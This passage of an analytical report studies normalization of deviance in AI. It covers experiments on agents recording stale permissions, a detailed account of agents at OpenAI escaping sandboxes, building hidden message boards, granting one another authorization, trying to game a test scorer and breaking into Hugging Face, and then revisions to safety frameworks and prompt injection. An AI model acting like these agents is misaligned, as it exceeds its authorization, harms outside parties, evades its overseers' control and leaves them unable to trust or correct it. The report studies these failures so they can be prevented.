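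| Tell the model to record only permissions from authorized people | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Rebuild the memory from the full history every three batches | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |

The starting figures differ slightly because the team averaged the results in two ways. Rebuilding worked best, but the model had to read up to three times as much text, and the benefit could fade quickly. In one small test, the system carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when a rebuild followed the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates came after the rebuild. The instruction to record only authorized permissions reduced unauthorized actions in purchasing and finance but nearly doubled them in cybersecurity, where the model more often failed to save legitimate changes.

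Storing each approval with its reason and expiry date would address the stale waiver more directly, but few systems seem to do anything similar. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found ways for agents to receive and check permissions but almost none to revoke them, let them expire or verify that they were still current. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes a way to trace an approval through an agent's software, including which later actions it allows and how long it lasts.

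Cerruti and colleagues didn't test expiry dates on their own, but their results suggest that recording more details isn't enough. Their structured records named the source of each permission, yet after repeated updates they led to more unauthorized actions than free-text notes did (27.7% against 14.9%). Even records that cited the right person could misstate what that person had allowed or whether the permission was still valid.

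The wording of a note also doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do with it. Liang and colleagues found that broader notes didn't consistently lead to more unsafe actions. An expiry date is therefore likely to work better if ordinary software enforces it than if the agent has to read and follow it. The software would still need an accurate record. In Cerruti and colleagues' event log, which used software in this way, the main weakness was that the model failed to record some approvals and revocations.

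## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face incident, May to July 2026

Researchers chose what the agents in the memory experiments could remember, but in the spring and summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI built their own shared memory inside a service meant for installing software. In July, hundreds of them used it to organize a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The incident may include two cases of drift. The agents went from asking one another for a missing file to attacking an outside company, and OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble but let the work continue. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report covering both and summarized it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account of what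 the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts, including the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that limit what an agent can reach. The agents in this case could install software through Artifactory, a package service they all shared. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its chain of thought shows that it didn't expect this to work. The next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own.

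By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet, partly by using information from these notes. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw some of the forbidden internet access. In late June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, took the service offline and closed the route the agents had used to gain control. It then built a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

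One of these evaluations was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. By the end of July 8, some were back on the internet and had a new message board. Two days later, one of them posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found online. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

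Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to its agents, and on July 20 it connected them to the break-in. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI went a week without knowing what its agents had done.

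### The message board as shared memory

Each agent was supposed to work alone, with only its own task and actions in its context. But when an agent read the board, other agents' requests, discoveries and plans entered its context too. Messages stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them had stopped running, so the board served as a persistent memory for a changing group of agents. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that took part between July 8 and July 13, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

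The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and asked for ideas. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger compute budget, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes. According to the notes, someone had already inspected a piece of source code, so the second agent decided that it didn't need to check. The second agent later gave other agents hundreds of assignments. Newcomers thus inherited a project already under way, much as new managers at NASA inherited exceptions their predecessors had accepted.

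Agents also used the board to decide what they were allowed to do. They posted HOLD to make others wait, GO to release them and VETO to block a plan. One agent, deciding how long to wait before taking over a silent agent's job, found that a third agent had faced a similar choice. It called this a "precedent" and reasoned, "We should mirror." Another agent noted that nobody had posted a HOLD on some newly found credentials and concluded that it was free to try them. It was judging its permissions by the group's rules instead of the user's instructions. This is the closest thing in the transcripts to a new standard replacing the old one.

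But the board can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had erased the first one and agents built another about a day after the restart. PHASEONE10841 started its board without knowing that other agents had set up a smaller one some hours earlier. Agents kept reaching the same idea independently, so they evidently didn't need an example in their context. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed. Rebuilding Artifactory removed the messages but couldn't undo any effect of that training on the model's weights.

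### Joining and declining

The attack grew quickly after one agent showed, early on July 11, that it could get files from a Hugging Face server. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the board had been working on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. In total, about 700 agents took part.

These shares describe only agents that had already found the board. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total. Those 1,200 had usually received tasks that seemed impossible. The figures therefore don't show that 90% of OpenAI's agents would attack another company given the chance.

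Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that breaking into outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents judged the action correctly and took it anyway, which makes them more like the agents in *Says Block, Still Acts* than the gatekeepers that Tian and colleagues tested, which mostly labeled a forbidden action ALLOWED before taking it.

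One agent's message could be enough to overcome another's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noting that the user had asked it to attack the test program, "not external HF". Then another agent, which had no authority to permit anything, posted GO and gave it six minutes. The first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"

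Some agents refused to take part. One saw that others were taking over Hugging Face servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won’t." A few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Others objected to a particular tactic. One agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but it was unsure whether this was ethical and asked the board to consent or veto. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent obeyed. Both agents were already helping to break into the company's servers when they ruled out the email.

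One would expect that contrast if hacking had become normal on the board and contacting strangers had not. It could also mean that the model's training had made it particularly wary of deceiving people. The agents described the hacking only as something to do despite the rules, not as acceptable.

Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts and found that only between three and six agents considered telling a human, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job. One asked itself whether it could notify anyone and answered, "No user." Others raised their concerns on the message board, which the agents carrying out the attack were using.

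The evidence about the agents' reasoning has weaknesses. The investigators could read only a small part of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was summarizing. The finding that agents often knew they were out of bounds comes from a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts. The direct quotations are more reliable than the counts, although OpenAI limited how many of them the investigators could publish.

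### Why the agents did it

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out a shortcut to the correct flag for any task, without needing anything from Hugging Face. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed its automatic scorer would reject a flag unless the agent had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer apparently made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

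Wijk and colleagues had an AI model list the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
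| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check the list of stated reasons carefully. It suggests that most agents joined the attack because they hoped to gain something from it, and that a minority joined because another agent had asked or needed help. But the list could easily miss imitation, since an agent that joins because 400 others have joined may write only about the scorer.

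#### Impossible tasks

Both investigations support this explanation. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents stuck on unsolved tasks also had more time to explore, since they couldn't finish. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, so some of the difference may come from the extra time rather than from the tasks being impossible.

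ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. If so, OpenAI's models must have produced correct flags for some impossible tasks by another route, and the scorer would have marked those answers as correct. An impossible task only partly explains why an agent looked for a way to cheat, because many people and programs give up instead.

#### Rewards for cheating

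OpenAI attributes the agents' persistence largely to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model.

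If this account is right, one successful exception made the next more likely, but the process differs from the one Vaughan described. NASA's reviewers took the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, whereas training rewarded these agents for the violation itself, without anyone having to reconsider the rule. This is closer to the case of the customer service agent that learned to grant bad refunds because they earned high ratings. OpenAI's evidence is a trend rather than an experiment, and the company says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". A direct test would be to train a similar model without those rewards and give it the same tasks.

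#### Training to collaborate

OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents through an approved tool. It believes that some agents generalized from this and left one another messages even when they didn't have the tool. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Such generalization would help explain why agents on separate tasks repeatedly invented message boards and why they trusted instructions from strangers. One researcher suggested a similar explanation to Wijk and colleagues, but investigating it was outside their remit.

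#### Precedents set by peers

The agent that wrote "peers doing it" gave other agents' conduct as a reason for its own. The GO message shows how a peer could change an agent's decision. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four main causes. Wijk and colleagues describe hundreds of agents switching to the attack soon after someone posted a working method.

The post could have caused that switch by showing that others were attacking Hugging Face or by telling newcomers how to do it. To separate these two effects, researchers could give one group of agents the method in a plain document and another group the same method in messages from peers who were using it. But the investigators couldn't run the research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

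Peer influence probably explains the speed of the attack better than its origin. The first agents to look for a way out had no peers to copy, so impossible tasks and training better explain their behavior. After that, the board let each discovery reach hundreds of agents that might never have made it themselves. This spread was faster than the drift at NASA, where the same few organizations took years to accept more damage. Agents also didn't have to change their beliefs, since one could join within minutes while still writing that the attack was wrong.

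Outside investigators have checked only part of this explanation. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all their data dates from July 7 or later. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI investigated and responded. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, and it removed some details of how it had trained the research model. The claim that rewarded cheating and collaboration training contributed to the behavior therefore rests on OpenAI's analysis alone.

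### What OpenAI's staff knew

The agents left a detailed record of their reasoning, but much less is public about what OpenAI's employees were thinking. They had at least three chances to notice the problem before the break-in:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Use of the message board and forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't report what they did |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | Advised that the run didn't have to stop |
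| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Repaired and rebuilt the service, then restarted evaluations on July 7 |

Vaughan's cycle runs from a signal of danger to official acceptance of the risk. For late May, only the signal is on record. The July response included an official acknowledgment and a review, but OpenAI restarted the evaluations because it thought it had fixed the problem, not because it had accepted the risk.

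OpenAI says that the message board's existence and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July incident. This fits structural secrecy better than knowing acceptance. One team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call staff had identified it on June 27, yet the leaders apparently knew of neither discovery. OpenAI explains that such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so each group may have seen a different problem without anyone hiding information. For example, a security team that finds an intruder's account will look for the vulnerability that let the intruder in, but may not ask why a model tried to get in.

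Secrecy doesn't explain June 27 well, though, because the responders had the main facts and let the run continue. They had traced the scanning to agents that were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't report why they let it continue. ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so network scanning may have looked like an ordinary side effect of the test, much as NASA's managers called familiar foam damage "in-family". Staff may also have been accustomed to models cheating, since OpenAI says cheating is common in training and that it has patched most of the cases it has seen.

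That would be normalization of deviance if earlier acceptances had shaped the decision, but no published evidence shows that they did. There is no sign that the on-call staff cited the events of May, or that anyone cited their advice when approving the July restart. Three separate misjudgments would leave the same record. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", which are two different failures. The July leaders seem to have missed the message board, while the June responders saw it and failed to act.

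The July restart resembles NASA's response to the 1983 foam loss, when it repaired the tiles and closed the matter without addressing why the foam had come off. OpenAI closed one route to administrator control and removed the shared credentials. It did not change the impossible tasks or the model that was looking for ways around them, and agents found another route within a day. It was reasonable to expect the fix to help, so this was partly a failure to learn enough from the outage rather than a refusal to learn.

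The important alerts are easier to pick out now than they were at the time. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have". OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of these signals in August. It has published its conclusions but not the messages and meeting notes behind them. Similar records from NASA made it possible to trace the agency's reasoning from one flight to the next.

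### Was this mainly a failure of control?

Cotra, speaking personally and not for the investigation, finds the incident far more serious than earlier known cases of AI misconduct. Cotra thinks it was more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to an AI takeover that would begin with agents taking control of the company that built them. Cotra also expects that within about six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and worries that a later group might hide better.

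The scale of the attack supports Cotra's concern, but "halfway" is a judgment, not a measurement. The agents were mostly trying to get a better score on a test. They reasoned a lot about deceiving the automatic scorer and very little about deceiving people. Many stopped running before the attack ended.

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see the incident mainly as a security failure. They argue that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions and that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. They think extra money is better spent on control than on alignment, meaning efforts to give models goals that lead them to behave as intended. But they don't consider control solved, and they concede they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

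OpenAI's own tests give some support to the claim about known methods. After the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software it provides to customers. It also found that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had such monitors in July but didn't run them on these evaluations. The tests are early, and OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what to look for, so the monitors may do less well against a new kind of misconduct.

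If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the main question is why OpenAI had these safeguards but left them off its most capable agents. OpenAI says it was measuring what a model could do at its most dangerous, which requires turning some safeguards off. That is a good reason to let an agent attack the test program, but it doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the agent's reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how AI companies are organized, so that they use the tools they have. Such standards would also have helped on June 27, when people had the tools they needed but didn't make the necessary decision.

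### New rules for stopping and restarting

OpenAI paused some of its training and changed how it handles warnings. Its monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

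OpenAI's rule reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's and Columbia's engineers faced, because the people who want to continue have to show that nothing is wrong. On June 27 the responders had confirmed the activity behind the alert, so they could not have called it false. They would have had to pause the run if the alert had counted as one of the most serious.

OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorized coordination between agents, with a response for each level of severity. The list will cover what employees notice as well as automatic alerts, so an observation like the one in late May should reach the security team. This may matter more than the 30-minute rule, because the people who saw the message board were not the people who decided what to do in July.

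The new rules will also specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. That would probably not have been enough on July 7, because OpenAI did approve that restart, according to Wijk and colleagues. Under the new rules, someone who knew only about the security hole could still have approved it. A restart rule would be stronger if it required the approver to see every earlier report about the same agents and to explain why they were unlikely to repeat the behavior by any method, not just the most recent one.

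OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards agents for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and it is teaching them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Agents also need someone they can notify when they think there is "no user."

Much of this was still unfinished in August, including software to shut down an evaluation if nobody answers an alert. The rules also depend on where OpenAI sets the threshold for a serious alert. Pausing a large run is expensive, and if most alerts are false, staff will have reason to raise the threshold or dismiss alerts faster. Hospital staff silenced their alarms under much less pressure. OpenAI could guard against this by recording every dismissed alert and having people outside the research teams check a sample against the original threshold.

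## AI developers across release cycles

No published record shows that one bad decision at OpenAI led to the next before the July intrusion. Barkett and colleagues look for normalization of deviance over a longer period, across successive model releases, as AI companies revise their safety rules between them. They argue that these companies show the conditions that preceded the Challenger disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

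### The argument from three disasters

Barkett and colleagues use Challenger to illustrate production pressure and false assurance from past success, and Three Mile Island to show how information gets lost. The plant's operators had long worked around small faults informally, without reporting or analyzing them. When a valve stuck open, they misread what was happening inside the reactor, and part of the core melted.

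The 737 MAX is their example of weak oversight. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing modified an old aircraft because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. It added software that pushed the nose down in rare conditions, then expanded the software's authority and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing judged each change acceptable. Its own employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee.

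According to Barkett and colleagues, AI companies race to release models and treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Their safety staff often have little say over releases, and the companies write and enforce their own rules. The researchers think the danger is greater than at NASA or Boeing because AI companies are young, their systems are harder to inspect, and all four conditions are present at once.

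The Boeing case doesn't fit the theory very well. The theory describes people who come to see a danger as normal, but Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. All three cases are also disasters, chosen because investigators documented them thoroughly. Barkett and colleagues accept that such cases can't show how often these conditions lead to failure.

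Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot offer a smoking gun" for AI, because the full evidence of normalization appears only after a disaster. Safety researchers have left AI companies in protest, and the companies have rewritten their rules, but both might also happen at organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. AI companies also know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the organization stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

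The argument is hard to disprove because it fits both quiet periods and public safety work. The proposed test of rule changes is valuable because its results could count against the argument.

### What a revision can reveal

Barkett and colleagues would compare the timing of revisions with safety findings and competitors' moves, and would also examine the wording. If the companies are normalizing deviance, the wording should become more permissive and provisions about competitors more entrenched. If they are learning, revisions should "qualify" or strengthen the thresholds. "Qualify" is a poor word here because a qualification can weaken a threshold as easily as sharpen it.

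The timing part of the test, used alone, would misclassify Challenger. NASA's reviewers changed their standard in response to inspections and tests, not a competitor's launch. An AI company could likewise find that its model has crossed a limit and raise the limit in response. So it also matters whether the new rule protects against the danger as well as the old one did.

Dates coincide easily, too. Suppose three rivals each release a major model every 90 days, on unrelated schedules. The chance that at least one of those releases falls within two weeks of any given date is

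1 − (1 − 28/90)³ ≈ 67%.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its safety framework eight times. About five of those revisions would fall close to a rival's release by chance, even if Anthropic ignored its rivals. The content of a revision and the reason for it are therefore better evidence of competitive pressure than its date.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment. Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the history since then:

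| Version | Main changes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Loosened: full tests every six months instead of three, no fixed safety buffer. Tightened: a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, new internal reports | Frequent deadlines made tests worse, and nobody could measure the buffer reliably |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Loosened: no promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Tightened: a threshold for helping state weapons programs | Thresholds don't come in neat levels |
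| 2.2, May 2025 | Loosened: the ASL-3 security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft isn't the main danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Loosened: the most ambitious safeguards become recommendations for the industry. Tightened: public risk reports and safety goals | One company can't control the overall risk |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated research, and that Anthropic may always pause | Readers found the wording unclear |
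| 3.2, April 2026 | Tightened: a trust that helps oversee the company can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | A closer match to the threat |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated research. Loosened: fewer employees see full risk reports. Tightened: Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | The threshold was hard to define, and some information is very sensitive |

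Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

#### A late test and a longer deadline

The October 2024 revision comes closest to an exception becoming the rule. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it fell short of the first version in four ways. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. It also had not designed its tests in one area to establish the required safety buffer, a sixfold margin between a model's current scale and a dangerous one. The new version dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

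There is good reason to see the longer interval as a sign of learning. Three months was a first guess in a field with no established practice, and Anthropic argues that the deadline led its teams to test often rather than well. The same revision required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

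Dropping the buffer is harder to defend. Anthropic said the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, and asked for informal estimates instead. But uncertainty about how close a model is to being dangerous is usually a reason for a wider margin.

#### A narrower standard just before its first use

ASL-3 is the set of stronger safeguards that Anthropic applies when a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security part of this standard. The standard had already excluded insiders working for the most sophisticated states, and the change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

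Anthropic's stated reason for narrowing the standard is that an attacker who wants a weapon is more likely to trick a public model into helping than to steal a model, and that few employees could steal one. This argument is about the threat and doesn't rely on past success. The timing still raises the suspicion that the company narrowed the standard because it couldn't meet it in time. Even that would be calculation or schedule pressure rather than normalization of deviance, because no model had yet needed the standard and so there were no earlier exceptions to get used to.

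#### Rivals become part of the rule

Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of other companies from more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, though it says this situation "has not yet arisen". The revision therefore anticipated competition rather than responding to a particular rival's move, so a test based on dates would miss the influence of competition.

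In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe. Neither commitment applies when two rivals are close and only one of them is careful, although competitive pressure is strongest then. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it does not commit to doing so.

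This writes production pressure into the policy. Anthropic didn't argue, as NASA did with its moving baseline, that larger breaches were acceptable because earlier ones had ended safely. But the policy does make other companies' conduct part of the standard, as Barkett and colleagues would expect.

Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the existing threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Because this safety finding and the competitive argument came so close together, we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

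The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, is more sympathetic. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both views can be right, since admitting that a promise was unrealistic makes the policy more accurate, but people who relied on the promise still lose its protection.

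#### Redefining a threshold as models approach it

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, to at least twice the earlier rate. If the effective computing behind AI normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year at double speed.

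The April and July revisions both excluded readings under which a model might have met the threshold sooner. In April, Anthropic specified that the pace of AI progress had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July, it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would be much slower without AI, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress and a steady trend suggests that progress will stay steady.

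That is a reasonable way to measure acceleration, but it leaves out another risk the policy addresses. Once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, a misaligned model could manipulate the evidence. That danger depends on how much of the work AI does, and it could grow while the overall pace of progress stays steady.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, a week after the July revision took effect. But METR thinks it's plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

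If Anthropic narrowed the definition to avoid crossing the threshold, the effect didn't last. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. NASA usually waited for damage and then explained why it was acceptable, whereas Anthropic declared the threshold met based partly on a forecast. This is some of the best evidence against steady drift at the company.

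Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Competition can therefore keep outsiders from seeing the records they would need to tell whether it is changing the rules. Inside the company, version 3.4 guarantees full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of to all regular staff.

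The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the oversight trust. The Columbia investigators wanted the people who grant waivers to be much more independent than this.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has revised its framework less often:

| Date | Main changes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | First version, with four levels of risk | |
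| April 2025 | Two levels instead of four, persuasion removed, a clause on rivals' releases, new areas of research | Clearer levels tied to specific commitments |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | The framework no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building |

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ruled out releasing a model with more than a "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), the 2025 version allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It required OpenAI to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

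Part of the apparent loosening comes from a change of labels. OpenAI applied the old "medium" limit to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new "high" level describes what a model can do before safeguards are applied. A model could therefore be "high" under the new version and still have passed under the old one. But the clause on rivals is a real change. If a careless company releases a dangerous model, a second release may add less harm, but it still adds some. If each company may relax its rules when another does, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

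OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, from the framework. It said it would handle this risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework can no longer block a release because of persuasion risks, so whether the change loosened safeguards depends on how strictly OpenAI applies those other measures.

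Experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. But the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the revision "isn’t much of a commitment" because it is vague about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. It also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about a model with critical capabilities.

That gap mattered sixteen months later. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting the framework.

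OpenAI's rewrite followed a safety finding and the Hugging Face break-in, so the timing alone suggests that the company was learning from them. But a company that rewrites its limits when a model reaches them could also be loosening them to accommodate the model. Which interpretation is right will depend on whether the new rules require more of a model like Astra than the old ones did. OpenAI did tighten its practice at the same time by requiring more monitoring.

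### Releasing agents with an unsolved weakness

Safety frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risks, but agents already in everyday use have a more ordinary weakness called prompt injection. An agent that summarizes its owner's email reads messages from strangers, and one may contain an instruction such as "forward the latest bank statement to this address". The agent should summarize the instruction but may follow it instead, because the model receives both the owner's request and the stranger's message as text in its context.

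The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in a December 2025 essay that the industry is normalizing this weakness. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his claim that companies let agents take consequential actions based on text that nobody has checked. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies and their customers relax or remove human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Willison, a programmer, asks whether anyone will care before an attack causes serious and widely reported economic harm.

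A quiet record is even weaker evidence here than it was for the shuttle, because attackers decide when to attack. If a fraction *a* of tasks contain an attack and a fraction *s* of attacks succeed, the chance of getting through *n* tasks unharmed is

(1 − *as*)ⁿ.

Suppose half of all attacks on an agent succeed, but only one task in a million contains an attack. A company running 10,000 tasks then has a 99.5% chance of seeing no harm. If criminals start targeting the same agents and one task in 1,000 contains an attack, that chance falls to 0.7%. The agent is equally vulnerable in both cases. Attackers will probably respond to how many people use an agent and what it can access, whereas the O-rings' behavior did not depend on how often NASA launched.

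Rehberger's account doesn't yet establish normalization in Vaughan's sense. Software security has an old standard against treating untrusted text as commands, but vendors may never have adopted it for agents, and so had no standard of their own to depart from. They may also understand the risk and accept it because the product is useful and rivals offer the same thing. The best evidence of normalization would be internal reviews in which a company gives an agent wider permissions because no attacks have occurred so far.

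Anthropic's policy describes a related limit. The company expects its safeguards to hold up against users who try to trick a model into helping with weapons, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. This disclosure is evidence that Anthropic isn't accepting the risk out of ignorance. It doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the answer could change as agents gain access to bank accounts or company servers.

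#### When users stop checking

Many agents ask their users for approval before they run a command or send a message. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, much as hospital staff stopped listening to alarms. The user may also switch to automatic approval. An instruction to stop asking can outlast the task it was meant for, as the experiments with agents' notes showed.

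If experienced users approve more requests automatically, that alone doesn't show they have become careless. Reading every request is tedious, and a person who watches the agent and steps in when it goes wrong may supervise it better than one who clicks "yes" fifty times. It would help to know how often the same users interrupt the agent. If they interrupt it less as automatic approval rises, they may have stopped watching, or the agent may have improved. If they interrupt it more, they have probably changed how they supervise.

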